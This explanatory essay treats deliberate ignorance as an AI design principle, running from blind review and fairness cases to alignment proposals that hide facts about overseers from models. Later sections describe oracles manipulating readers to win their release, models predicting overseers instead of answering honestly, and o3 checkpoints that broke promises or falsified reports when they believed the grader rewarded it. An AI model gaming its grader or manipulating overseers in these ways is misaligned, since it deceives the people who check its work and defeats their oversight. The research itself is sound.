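# Deliberate ignorance as a design principle for trustworthy AI systems

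## What deliberate ignorance means for an AI system

Deliberate ignorance is a choice not to seek or use available information. In AI design, it means withholding a fact from a model because the designer expects the model to judge or behave better without it. Courts, scientific journals and banks have long applied the same idea to people.

Marking an essay is a simple case. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three commercial language models four texts he had written, including a sample exam answer and an assignment for a teaching certificate, and asked them to mark the quality of the writing out of ten. He submitted each text under six filenames. One was "Document", and the others added a source, such as "from Sergey", "from Chen" or "from ChatGPT". He collected 152 marks for every combination of model, text and filename. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer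 0.22 points more with "from Chen" in the filename than with "from Sergey", but gave the teaching assignment 0.21 points less. On a passage from a book for general readers, changing only the filename moved that model's average mark by as much as 0.85 points, about 44% of the gap between its averages for the best and worst of the four texts.

An examiner can't remove the effect of a name by applying a fixed correction to the marks afterwards, because the effect changes direction from one text to the next. It is simpler to remove the name before the model reads the text. The name then can't cause a difference between students' marks, although the unlabelled mark is not necessarily the true one. Popov found that the models often marked unlabelled files lower than files with a person's name.

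### Who chooses, and who stays ignorant

Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, and Christoph Engel, a legal scholar, define deliberate ignorance as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information". Teichman, Talley and colleagues adopt that definition in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, a chapter on how law and organisations manage what people know. In the most familiar cases, people choose ignorance for themselves. For example, after German reunification, former East Germans could read the files that the secret police had kept on them, but probably most of those with files did not. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes a group, including the novelist Günter Grass, who declined to read their files because the knowledge would have turned them against an informer whose reasons they could not know.

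A language model's designer, not the model itself, chooses what the model will not know, just as a journal editor conceals an author's identity from the reviewers. Teichman and colleagues treat this kind of arrangement as a relation between a principal and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf.

The change lets the designer, who still has the fact, put it back, run the case again and compare the answers. Grass could not make that comparison on himself. But a person who has chosen not to know has a reason to avoid clues, whereas training pushes a model to use any clue that improves its output. The designer therefore cannot assume that deleting a fact will keep it hidden.

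### Blind review, rules of evidence and information barriers

In double-blind review, the specialists who recommend for or against publishing a paper don't know who wrote it, and the researcher who wrote it doesn't know who they are. This guards against reviewers judging the researcher's reputation instead of the work. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, call it the scientific community's primary defence against bias over status and affiliation. Ballantyne and Celniker, in *No Peeking*, argue that blinding should be the default in scientific review because it makes science more credible as well as more impartial. Credibility is a separate benefit because an outsider can trust a blinded verdict without having to trust the reviewer's self-control.

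In a jury trial, the judge decides what the jurors may hear. Under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision on guilt, because jurors might convict the defendant for a bad past instead of for the act in question. If the jurors hear of the record anyway, perhaps from a witness, the judge instructs them to disregard it, though they still know about it. Teichman and colleagues cite studies of judicial decisions which suggest that people often cannot ignore relevant information, though in some cases they have managed to.

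A bank may be advising a company on a secret takeover while its own traders deal in that company's shares. If the advisers talked to the traders, the bank could profit at the expense of investors who didn't know about the takeover. Unlike reviewers and jurors, who may go wrong without meaning to, the traders would be tempted to use the information competently for the wrong party. The bank therefore sets up an information barrier, with separate staff, separate files and a compliance office that controls what passes between them. A law firm does much the same when it hires a lawyer who once worked for the other side in a current case. Teichman and colleagues give the example of an accounting firm that audits a client and also sells it business advice. In each case, the organisation as a whole has the information, but the part that makes the decision does not.

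### Four ways to keep a fact from affecting a model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developer collects an enormous body of writing, the training data, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, the weights, until it predicts that writing well. What the model has learned about the world is spread across the weights, so nobody can simply look up a fact there and delete it. The model computes each answer from the weights and the context, which is the text it has been given, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the results of any searches it has run. A fact can therefore reach an answer through either the weights or the context, and a designer who blocks one route may leave the other open.

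The developer's first opportunity to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which happens before training. The developer searches the training data for material that contains the unwanted knowledge and removes it, so the model never learns from it. This decision applies to every future user, and the developer can reverse it only by further training.

If the weights already contain the knowledge, the developer can attempt unlearning, which means changing the trained model to remove that knowledge. Because the knowledge is not stored in any single place, the developer has to judge from the model's behavior whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the outputs.

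Leaving the fact out of the context takes much less work. Someone deletes the name from the essay before the model sees it, as a journal editor does for blind review, and can decide case by case whether to do so. This blinding fails if the model can fill in the missing fact from its weights. A model that saw a famous essay in training may recognize the author without a name, so Popov used texts that had never been online for his main experiment. Blinding is also harder when the model is an agent that opens files and searches the web, because its context fills up with material that no one has checked beforehand.

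The remaining method is to include the fact and ask the model to disregard it. The fact is still in the context, so the model computes every word of its answer from text that includes it. Since true ignorance requires the fact to be absent, the model can at best simulate ignorance by behaving as if it lacked the fact.

Earlier writing on algorithms can obscure this difference. Teichman and colleagues give one reason to think computers are effective tools for deliberate ignorance: people can instruct them to disregard information. This is true of a conventional program, where a programmer can delete a variable from a formula so that it no longer directly affects the result. An instruction to a language model to disregard information in its context does not remove that information, but only adds more text for the model to process.

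Language models have one advantage over jurors, who cannot unhear what a witness said. A designer can give the case, without the biasing fact, to a fresh run of the same model with an empty context. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are no better than people at simulating how they would respond without the biasing information, but that a model can get an answer from a blinded copy of itself by calling its own API.

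### Biasing, forbidden and dangerous facts

The case for hiding a fact from a model depends on why the model shouldn't have it. A biasing fact is irrelevant to the question but changes the answer anyway. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on public controversies. When no source was given, average agreement stayed above 90% regardless of which model wrote the statements and which judged them. Naming a source changed the ratings. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". If the task is to judge the argument, leaving out the author's nationality loses no relevant information, and fairness and accuracy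 are both reasons to remove it.

A relevant but forbidden fact helps to predict the answer, but the law or a moral principle rules out using it. The standard example is a defendant's criminal record. Hertwig and colleagues note that jurors may not use the record to decide guilt, yet it plays a crucial role in the sentence, so whether the record is forbidden depends on the question being decided. Hiding such a fact usually reduces accuracy, and the argument for doing so has to come from rights or fair procedure.

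A dangerous fact is one that somebody could use to do harm, such as a method for making a biological weapon. The designer withholds such facts from the model to keep them from its users, regardless of how good the model's judgement is. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes one such effort, Deep Ignorance, in which the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute filtered risky information out of training data. This approach also withholds knowledge from people who have legitimate uses for it. Some alignment proposals would also withhold facts that the model itself might misuse, such as how its overseers check its work.

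### Concealment and wilful blindness

A model that conceals its reasoning or deliberately underperforms on a test presents the reverse problem, because it has information that its users lack. The remedies are disclosure and inspection, which can conflict with blinding because published inspection methods may end up in the next model's training data.

Wilful blindness, which means avoiding knowledge to escape blame, is close to deliberate ignorance and easily confused with it. Teichman and colleagues imagine an oil company whose manager publicly praises its reserves while a colleague in the field knows that they are almost exhausted. Some American courts consider only the state of mind of the employee who made the statement, which gives the company a reason to keep its spokespeople uninformed. Other courts combine what all the employees know, so the company gains no advantage from keeping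 them uninformed.

Wilful blindness is a temptation with AI too. An employer that never records applicants' race can truthfully say that its hiring model did not receive it, but this also makes it much harder to find out whether the model treats racial groups differently. One way to tell blinding from wilful blindness is to ask whether someone accountable still has the hidden information and uses it to check the results.

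### A programme for people, institutions and machines

Hertwig and colleagues have proposed the broadest programme for using blinding this way. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people would choose fair principles for a society if they didn't know their own place in it, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance". No real decision-maker can fully meet that condition, but institutions can hide particular facts, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. Hertwig and colleagues ask how far algorithms could do the same, and they spend much of their answer warning about proxies, which are visible features that correlate with a hidden fact and so help to guess it. One widely used medical algorithm received no information about race, but it still gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients in comparable health. It used past spending to measure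 illness, and unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients.

Blinding can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that leaves out gender overestimates women's risk. Hertwig and colleagues, citing work by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, report that including gender would allow courts to detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety.

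Because of these difficulties, they favour simple, transparent algorithms in which people decide at the outset which attributes count, and surveys to find out which attributes the public thinks a system should ignore. Under the European rule of data minimisation, an organisation collects only the personal data it needs. They would extend this rule to "inference minimisation", which would also bar a system from deducing certain characteristics from other data. They would also use algorithms to hide information from people. For example, software could hide the first doctor's diagnosis from the second doctor to read an X-ray.

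The first of these proposals does not suit language models well. A designer cannot remove an attribute from an essay as easily as from a list, and a ban on inference is hard to enforce on a system that may infer without any visible step. The demand for proof still applies in full. "A blind algorithm cannot be presumed to be bias-free", Hertwig and colleagues write, and its designers must show that it is unbiased in the situations where it will be used.

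### What the evidence has to settle

A test of whether withholding a fact helps needs to include a model that has the fact but is instructed to disregard it, since an instruction is easier to implement than redaction. The test also needs to measure what is lost by withholding the fact. The example of gender and reoffending shows that even a fact with an obvious potential for prejudice can carry information that a fair decision needs.

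An AI system may be able to infer information that was withheld from it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o school essays without any details of the writers. When it guessed, the model was right about the writer's gender in roughly 86 to 96% of cases, depending on the essay topic, and about whether English was the writer's first language in 75 to 87%.

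It can be hard to tell whether a hidden fact has affected a decision. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a test in which the testing company ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 student essays without telling it the students' race. On a six-point scale, the model marked the essays almost a point lower than human raters did, and took a further quarter of a point off those by Asian American students. It may have picked up the writers' background from their prose, or it may have penalised a feature of style that is more common in those essays. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

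## Formal arguments about when less information improves a decision

Anyone who receives a free piece of information can ignore it, so it is not obvious how having it could make a decision worse. The statistician David Blackwell gave this thought an exact form in the early 1950s. His theorem concerns a single decision-maker who is unsure about some state of the world, such as whether a paper is good, and has to choose an action, such as accepting it. Call the state θ, the action a and the resulting payoff u(a, θ). Before choosing, the decision-maker may see a signal s, such as a referee's report. If they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and then take the best action, it follows that

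E[ max over a of E[u(a, θ) | s] ] ≥ max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the average payoff from choosing after seeing the signal, and the right side is the average payoff from choosing without it. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who sees the signal can still take the action they would have chosen without it.

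The full theorem compares any two signals. If adding random noise to signal A or deleting part of it can produce signal B, then every decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their payoffs. The converse also holds, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to signals with finitely many outcomes. The theorem applies to blinded review, with the original paper as A and the blinded paper as B, because anyone who has the original can delete the author's name.

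Blinding can therefore improve decisions only if one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The decision-maker may misuse the information or have a different goal from the person it works for, or other people may behave differently because it has the information.

### When the judge misuses the information

Suppose half of all papers are good, and a judge who reads a paper reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Each paper also carries a label that marks its author as famous or not. A judge who used only the label, calling a paper good if its author is famous and bad otherwise, would be right a fraction q of the time, where q is at least 0.5. The label's errors are independent of the reader's.

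A blind judge, who sees only the reading, is right with probability 0.8, and a judge who always follows the label is right with probability q. An ideal judge sees both and, when they disagree, sides with the more reliable one, so this judge is right with probability max(0.8, q).

| Judge | q = 0.6 | q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge, sees the label | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Blind judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
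| Judge who always follows the label | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At q = 0.6, the reading and the label are both right on 48 papers in 100 and both wrong on 8. Only the reading is right on 32, and only the label on 12. The judge who follows the label gets 48 + 12 = 60 right, and hiding the label raises this to 48 + 32 = 80. At q = 0.85, only the label is right on 17 papers and only the reading on 12, so the same judge gets 5 fewer right when the label is hidden. Hiding the label helps this judge only when q is below 0.8.

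Most judges rely on a label without following it every time. If a judge sides with the label in a share w of disagreements, the score is 0.8 + w(q − 0.8). The value of w changes how much the label helps or hurts, but whether it helps depends only on whether q exceeds 0.8. To justify hiding a fact, a designer therefore has to show both that the model relies on it and that it is a worse guide than the model's own reading. This is easy for a student's name on an exam answer, where q is presumably close to 0.5, but much harder for a researcher's track record.

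The ideal judge gains nothing from the label at q = 0.6, but only because it has two options. The verdict is right about 86% of the time when the label agrees with the reading and about 73% of the time when it disagrees. If the judge could send doubtful papers to a second reader, even this weak label would help identify them.

Blinding forces w to zero, while an instruction to disregard the label relies on the judge to set w to zero. An ideal judge could do this, but experiments are needed to determine whether people and language models can.

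Following an unreliable label is an extreme form of overreaction. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works through a milder case. A decision-maker can do nothing, which pays 0, or act, which gains 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state is above 60%. That probability starts at 50%, and a signal then either reveals that the state is bad or raises the probability to 9/16, about 56%. Someone who follows Bayes' rule still does nothing and loses nothing. Someone who overreacts, and takes the probability to be 62.5%, acts and loses an average of about 1.9 each time the encouraging signal arrives, so they would have done better without the signal.

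Underreaction, in which beliefs move only part of the way they should, is a milder fault. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that an underreacting decision-maker never does worse with a signal than with none, whereas for anyone who overreacts, a signal can cause an arbitrarily large loss in some decision. Yet even an underreacting decision-maker can do worse with a more detailed signal than with a cruder one. With the same payoffs, someone whose beliefs move only half as far as they should earns 5 on average with a crude signal that puts the probability at either 0 or 3/4. They earn about 4.6 with a finer signal that splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8, because at 5/8 they should act but don't. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort correct beliefs in a consistent way, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and that strictly more information is useful for some decision.

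The case for blinding a model is strongest for the kinds of facts it overreacts to. The clearest example is a fact with no bearing on the question, such as the speaker's nationality in Germani and Spitale's experiment, because it should not change the model's judgment at all.

People often decline to blind themselves to information even when doing so would help them. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) reviews research on evaluators who can choose whether to see potentially biasing information, and points to curiosity and mistaken beliefs about its value as reasons. A designer who decides what a model will see is less likely to be swayed by curiosity about each case, but can overestimate q just as easily.

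### When the judge has a different goal

Blackwell's inequality concerns the decision-maker's payoff. If a bank's traders learn of a client's secret takeover plan, the information raises their payoff, as the theorem predicts, but at the client's expense. When an agent's interests are directly opposed to its principal's, any gain the agent makes from information is a loss to the principal.

If a model misuses a fact because it reasons poorly, a designer can improve its reasoning instead of withholding the fact. But better reasoning makes the fact more dangerous when the model is pursuing something its operator doesn't want. The argument applies to an AI model only to the extent that its goals differ from its operator's.

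People can have a conflict of this kind with their own future selves. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider someone deciding how much to consume of a product that affects their later welfare. The person's preferences are time-inconsistent, so what they want in the moment differs from what they wanted when planning ahead. They can learn about the later effects at no cost, but can't bind themselves to a plan. Such a person may rationally stop learning before they know what those effects are. For example, someone who avoids a product out of vague fear might learn that the harm is modest, and then consume more than their earlier self would have wanted. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium in which the person stays partly ignorant is better for their successive selves than the one in which they learn everything.

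The result assumes that the person cannot commit. This assumption fits AI systems poorly because a designer can restrict a model from outside, for instance by removing a tool or capping an agent's spending, and so has less need to restrain it through ignorance.

### When other people respond to what the judge knows

The fame-label example took the quality of papers as given, but authors decide how hard to work, and what a reviewer knows may affect that decision. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) analyses an evaluator who sees an imperfect signal of a project's quality. The evaluator cannot commit in advance to a standard for accepting the project, but can choose in advance between informed review, which reveals the applicant's ability, and blind review, which doesn't.

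Under informed review, the evaluator knows each applicant's ability and sets a standard that is too lenient for able applicants and too strict for weak ones, compared with the standard that best balances effort against the selection of good projects. Able applicants can get by with less effort, and weak ones may see little point in trying. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it discards information that would help pick good projects. Taylor and Yildirim find that the evaluator prefers blind review when most applicants are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the signal of quality is precise. If the signal is precise, knowing the applicant's ability adds little.

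Authors can respond to an AI reviewer much as they do to a human one, so that part of the argument carries over. The assumption that the evaluator can't commit to a standard is more doubtful. A conference could fix its software's standard before anyone submits a paper, and might then show the software an author's record without the standard softening. A numerical cut-off is easy to fix in advance, but a language model's standard depends on its weights and prompt, and a conference can't be sure that standard will stay the same once an author's record is in the context.

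*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) adds prejudice, which Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator lacks. An evaluator values a musician at quality of performance plus ability, each scored 1 or 2, and subtracts a penalty β if the musician is a woman. The alternative to hiring the applicant is a random substitute, worth 2.5 on average when β = 1. A highly able man who performs badly is worth 3, so he gets the job without effort, while an equally able woman who performs badly is worth 2 and is rejected. In a blind audition, the evaluator must decide from the performance alone.

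Droege shows that above a certain level of prejudice, even the prejudiced evaluator prefers to commit to a blind audition, because it induces able musicians to work hard and keeps weaker ones from applying. Able women prefer it too. When prejudice is low, only the less able women gain from a blind audition. The main result holds only if effort shows reliably in the performance. If it doesn't, a blind audition may lose its advantage, and in some cases neither kind of audition is worth holding.

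People may also respond to how a judge scores their work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) models AI research and peer review as a system in which authors and evaluators adapt to one another. It draws on an older economic result that rewarding what is easy to measure diverts effort from what is hard to measure. Authors may focus on whatever gets papers accepted and neglect difficult verification.

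One remedy for gaming is to hide the scoring rule from the people being scored. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite the law school rankings by U.S. News, which published its weights: 40% for perceived quality, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for faculty resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates.

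Ederer and colleagues analyse a worker who divides effort between two tasks and knows which one comes more easily, while the employer does not know and wants both done. Pay is a weighted sum of measured performance on the two tasks. They prove that if the worker knows the weights, no menu of such contracts can get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both. The employer can instead commit to toss a coin after the work is done to choose between a formula that favours one task and one that favours the other. A risk-averse worker then spreads effort across both tasks as insurance.

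The employer must pay risk-averse workers more to accept this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that a transparent contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to balance the tasks, or if the employer does not value balance enough. The opaque contract is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when the worker is very risk-averse and performance is easy to measure accurately.

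These assumptions fit the people who submit work to an AI judge better than they fit a model in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, so training is roughly risk-neutral. If a coin toss decides which of two tasks gets a weight of 1 and which gets 0.2, each has an average weight of 0.6, and the model earns the highest average reward by concentrating on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues also consider only simple weighted sums, partly because people struggle to understand complicated contracts. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex transparent contract could achieve the same result for less pay. A developer can program a complicated reward directly, such as the lower of the two scores, and then does not need to hide the weights for this purpose.

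In other situations, a decision-maker gains because everyone can see that it does not know something. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) describes a government agency that is buying internet service and needs one of two equally likely technical solutions. The agency publishes a report that reveals which one it needs. A small company can invest in either solution before bidding, or not invest and bid high. A large company chooses only between bidding high and bidding low.

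If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution, the large one responds with a low bid, and each earns 1. If the small company visibly refuses to read it, investing is no longer worth the risk, so the large company can safely bid high and each earns 2. The small company benefits from its ignorance because it leads its rival to bid higher. The agency, which is the customer, gets nothing instead of 1.

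The refusal works only if the other company can observe it and the small company can't reverse it. Otherwise the small company would do at least as well by reading the report in secret. An AI system meets the first condition more easily than a person does, because an operator can record everything that enters a model's context and show the record to an outsider. The second condition is harder to meet, because the operator can run the same model again with the report included. A credible commitment would need someone else to control either the report or the model.

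Ignorance of this kind can also protect the weaker side in a deal. Taneva and Wiseman cite work on suppliers who hesitate to invest because a powerful customer might learn their costs and then negotiate a price that removes the return. A customer who publicly commits not to learn those costs may persuade suppliers to invest. An AI purchasing agent with no access to suppliers' accounts could have the same effect, under the same two conditions.

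### The veil of ignorance and the price of hiding a relevant fact

John Rawls's veil of ignorance provides a moral reason for withholding information, apart from any gain in accuracy. The people behind the veil don't know anyone's social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions, including their own. As Hertwig and colleagues describe it, they know only the characteristics and interests that matter to them as free and equal moral persons. Rawls withholds the other facts because people could use them to choose rules that favour themselves.

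The veil of ignorance hides facts from the people who choose the rules, but applying a fair rule often requires those facts. People behind the veil might well agree to support anyone with a disability, but an official could not carry out that decision without finding out who was disabled. Ignorance can also shield wrongdoing. Hertwig and colleagues mention child-abuse cases in sport and education in which people in authority appear to have ignored troubling information.

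Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that gender-blind scores overstate women's risk of reoffending shows what it can cost to hide a relevant fact. Some invented figures show how the error leads to unnecessary detention. Suppose that a court has 400 defendants awaiting trial, 100 in each of four groups, with these chances of reoffending if released:

| Criminal record | Men | Women | Gender-blind score |
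|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 30% |

A court that uses the gender-blind score detains the 200 people with long records and prevents 80 of them from reoffending. A court that also knows each defendant's gender could detain 25 fewer people and still prevent 80 from reoffending, by detaining all 100 men with long records and 75 of the men with medium ones.

But the informed court detains no women. It detains 75 men with medium records while releasing women with longer records, and those men could reasonably object that the court is detaining them for their sex. This objection is the argument for treating gender as a forbidden fact even though it is relevant.

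The veil of ignorance does not clearly favour the blind court. Someone who did not know which of the 400 defendants they would be, and cared only about staying free, would choose to let the court see gender, because their chance of detention would be about 44% with the informed court and 50% with the blind one. Someone who also cared about not being detained because of their sex might accept the higher risk, but the blind court would protect them from this only if nothing else in the file revealed the defendant's gender.

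## Alignment proposals that keep an AI ignorant of its overseers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In much of this work, people, or software that stands in for them, score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Suppose engineers rate a model's reports on bridge designs and regularly overlook one kind of fault. They mark the model wrong when it reports that fault and give it full marks when it reports what it predicts they will believe, so training favours predicting the engineers' beliefs over examining the designs.

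A model trained to answer questions might learn to predict what its overseers would say instead of answering honestly. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, calls the first behavior the "instrumental policy" and the second the "intended policy". A model can follow the instrumental policy only if it can predict its overseers, so some researchers have considered keeping it from learning about them.

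### Systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Kumar (2019) want more work on designs for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities or better) that don't use human models. They use "human models" for anything a system learns about what people want or how they think and behave. Much safety research relies on such models because human values are hard to write down, so it has a system learn them from people's choices, statements or approval.

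One example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers try it on imaginary cities, and the designs look good to them. If the system knows nothing about people, the designs most likely look good because they are good. If it has a detailed model of people, the designs may only be good at winning approval, and the developers have only their own judgement to check them with.

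Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the designs are good, and testers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good about 82% of the time. If the system makes its bad designs as persuasive as its good ones, testers approve 90% of both, and an approved design is good only half the time, the same as without testing.

The proposal works only if the system can do its job without knowing about people and its training teaches it nothing about them. Those conditions are plausible for a system that proves theorems or designs engines, but not for one that teaches, gives medical advice or negotiates. Garrabrant and Kumar acknowledge that avoiding human models seems difficult. They propose research on designs without human models alongside research that uses them, and would rather see people try concrete designs than develop more theory.

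Keeping an AI ignorant of people has become harder since 2019, because language models learn by predicting what people wrote and so model people from the start of training. Filtering out text about AI and its oversight would hide much less from a model than Garrabrant and Kumar had in mind. A narrow system trained on mathematics or physical simulations comes closer to what they had in mind, but it would not stop other developers from building systems that model people. Its value therefore depends on what its owners could achieve with it before others build those systems.

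### An oracle that earns points only for unread answers

In this literature, an oracle is a powerful AI that can only answer questions. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) point out that most oracle designs still give the system a motive to manipulate its readers through its answers. Their main remedy removes the reward for influencing people, without restricting what the oracle knows about them.

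Suppose people ask an oracle whether a bank will survive the year. The bank has a 90% chance of surviving if the oracle says nothing or predicts survival. If the oracle publicly predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. An oracle that earns a point for each correct prediction therefore does best by predicting failure, because that prediction always makes itself true.

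In the counterfactual design, a random mechanism occasionally withholds the answer from everyone. Software later compares the withheld answer with what happened and awards points for accuracy. Answers that people read earn nothing. Call the answer a, the outcome y, the accuracy score S(a, y), and the event that nobody reads the answer U. The oracle's expected reward is

P(U) × E[ S(a, y) | U ]

The oracle cannot change P(U), the probability that its answer is withheld, so it scores best by giving the answer most likely to be accurate if nobody reads it. If the mechanism withholds one answer in 100, predicting survival earns 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 points on average, and predicting failure earns 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The oracle therefore predicts survival, however well it understands depositors.

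The AI must not know whether anyone will read a particular answer. If it could tell that people would read the answer, every possible answer would earn zero, and the scoring would no longer give it a reason to be accurate or harmless. Some answers must also actually be withheld, and software must be able to score them without a person seeing them. This suits forecasts, but not plans that can be judged only by carrying them out. An agent that sends messages and edits files has no obvious equivalent of an unread answer.

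For other questions, Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a second design, which limits how much information an answer can carry. A choice from a list of ten options conveys at most about 3.3 bits, too little for elaborate persuasion.

Critics have found ways that an oracle might still influence people under the counterfactual design. If the operators repeat the question after the mechanism withholds an answer, the world in which the oracle earns its points includes a later answer that somebody reads. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online post presenting the design, favours repeating questions less often. Another commenter imagines many similar oracles, each treating its own choice as a sign of what the others will choose. If a certain answer would persuade readers to release one oracle, which would then release the rest, an oracle might give that answer even when nobody will read its own output.

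The formula also describes a system that maximises its score exactly, whereas training produces one that has only scored well so far. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* accepts that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, to the extent that their design makes them disregard the consequences of their predictions. But such disregard is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knows how to train for it. The versions that developers have some idea how to build are also less safe than some that they have no idea how to build.

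### Hiding people from a model that answers questions

Christiano considers withholding facts about people and some details of the training process from a model, so that answering honestly is easier for it than predicting its overseers. Whether this works depends on how the model would otherwise learn to imitate them.

The AI might already have a model of people, learned for some other purpose, and reuse it to work out what they would say. Hiding all information about people would completely prevent this, because the AI would have nothing to reuse. Alternatively, the AI might learn to translate its own picture of the world into the one people have, and answer from that. Hiding information about people would not prevent this, because the training answers already reveal how people see the world. In the bridge example, the engineers' marks would show the AI which fault they overlook, even if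 it had never read anything about engineers.

Even the first route by which an AI could learn about its overseers is hard to close. Christiano notes that the things people make carry information about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. An AI may not need this information to answer honestly, but a policy somewhere between honesty and imitation could exploit it. Moderate leakage might be harmless, but the possibility of it made Christiano quite uncomfortable.

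Christiano's more general objection is to "security through obscurity", the computer-security term for protection that lasts only as long as outsiders don't know how a system works. A design that is safe because a model lacks certain facts stops being safe when a user mentions them, a web search turns them up or a more capable successor works them out. Cryptographers avoid this problem by publishing their methods and keeping only a key secret, because they can pick a key at random and replace it if it leaks. Nobody can replace the facts about how people think. Christiano has some hope for an approach closer to a key, in which other AI systems take part in training and make the process too complex for the model to predict.

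One response is to make the model forget the dangerous fact whenever it learns it. A comment below Christiano's post describes this as a contest. A second program, the adversary, tries to extract the fact from the model's intermediate calculations, and the developer trains the model until the adversary fails. The contest is informative only if the adversary does not already know the fact. Developers can ensure this for a random number, but for facts about people they would need to repeat the training in worlds where people were different. They could use an adversary too limited to learn about people by itself, but then the main model might disguise what it knows.

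Christiano concludes that hiding is probably not a good solution, and strongly prefers methods that work even when the model understands people and its own training well. He concedes that hiding would defeat his specific arguments that the problem is hard, and says he might return to it if other approaches fail.

### Experiments on models that please their grader

These proposals rest on argument, but researchers have since measured how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence reward-seeking. It can be invisible in ordinary use. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its tests to pass but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it, and so behaves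 just as a well-intentioned model would.

To expose the difference, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while users or the developer prefer its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test and therefore sided with the user.

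They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The first tests used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed much less change.

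Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
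|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that Kimi learned the cheating less thoroughly.

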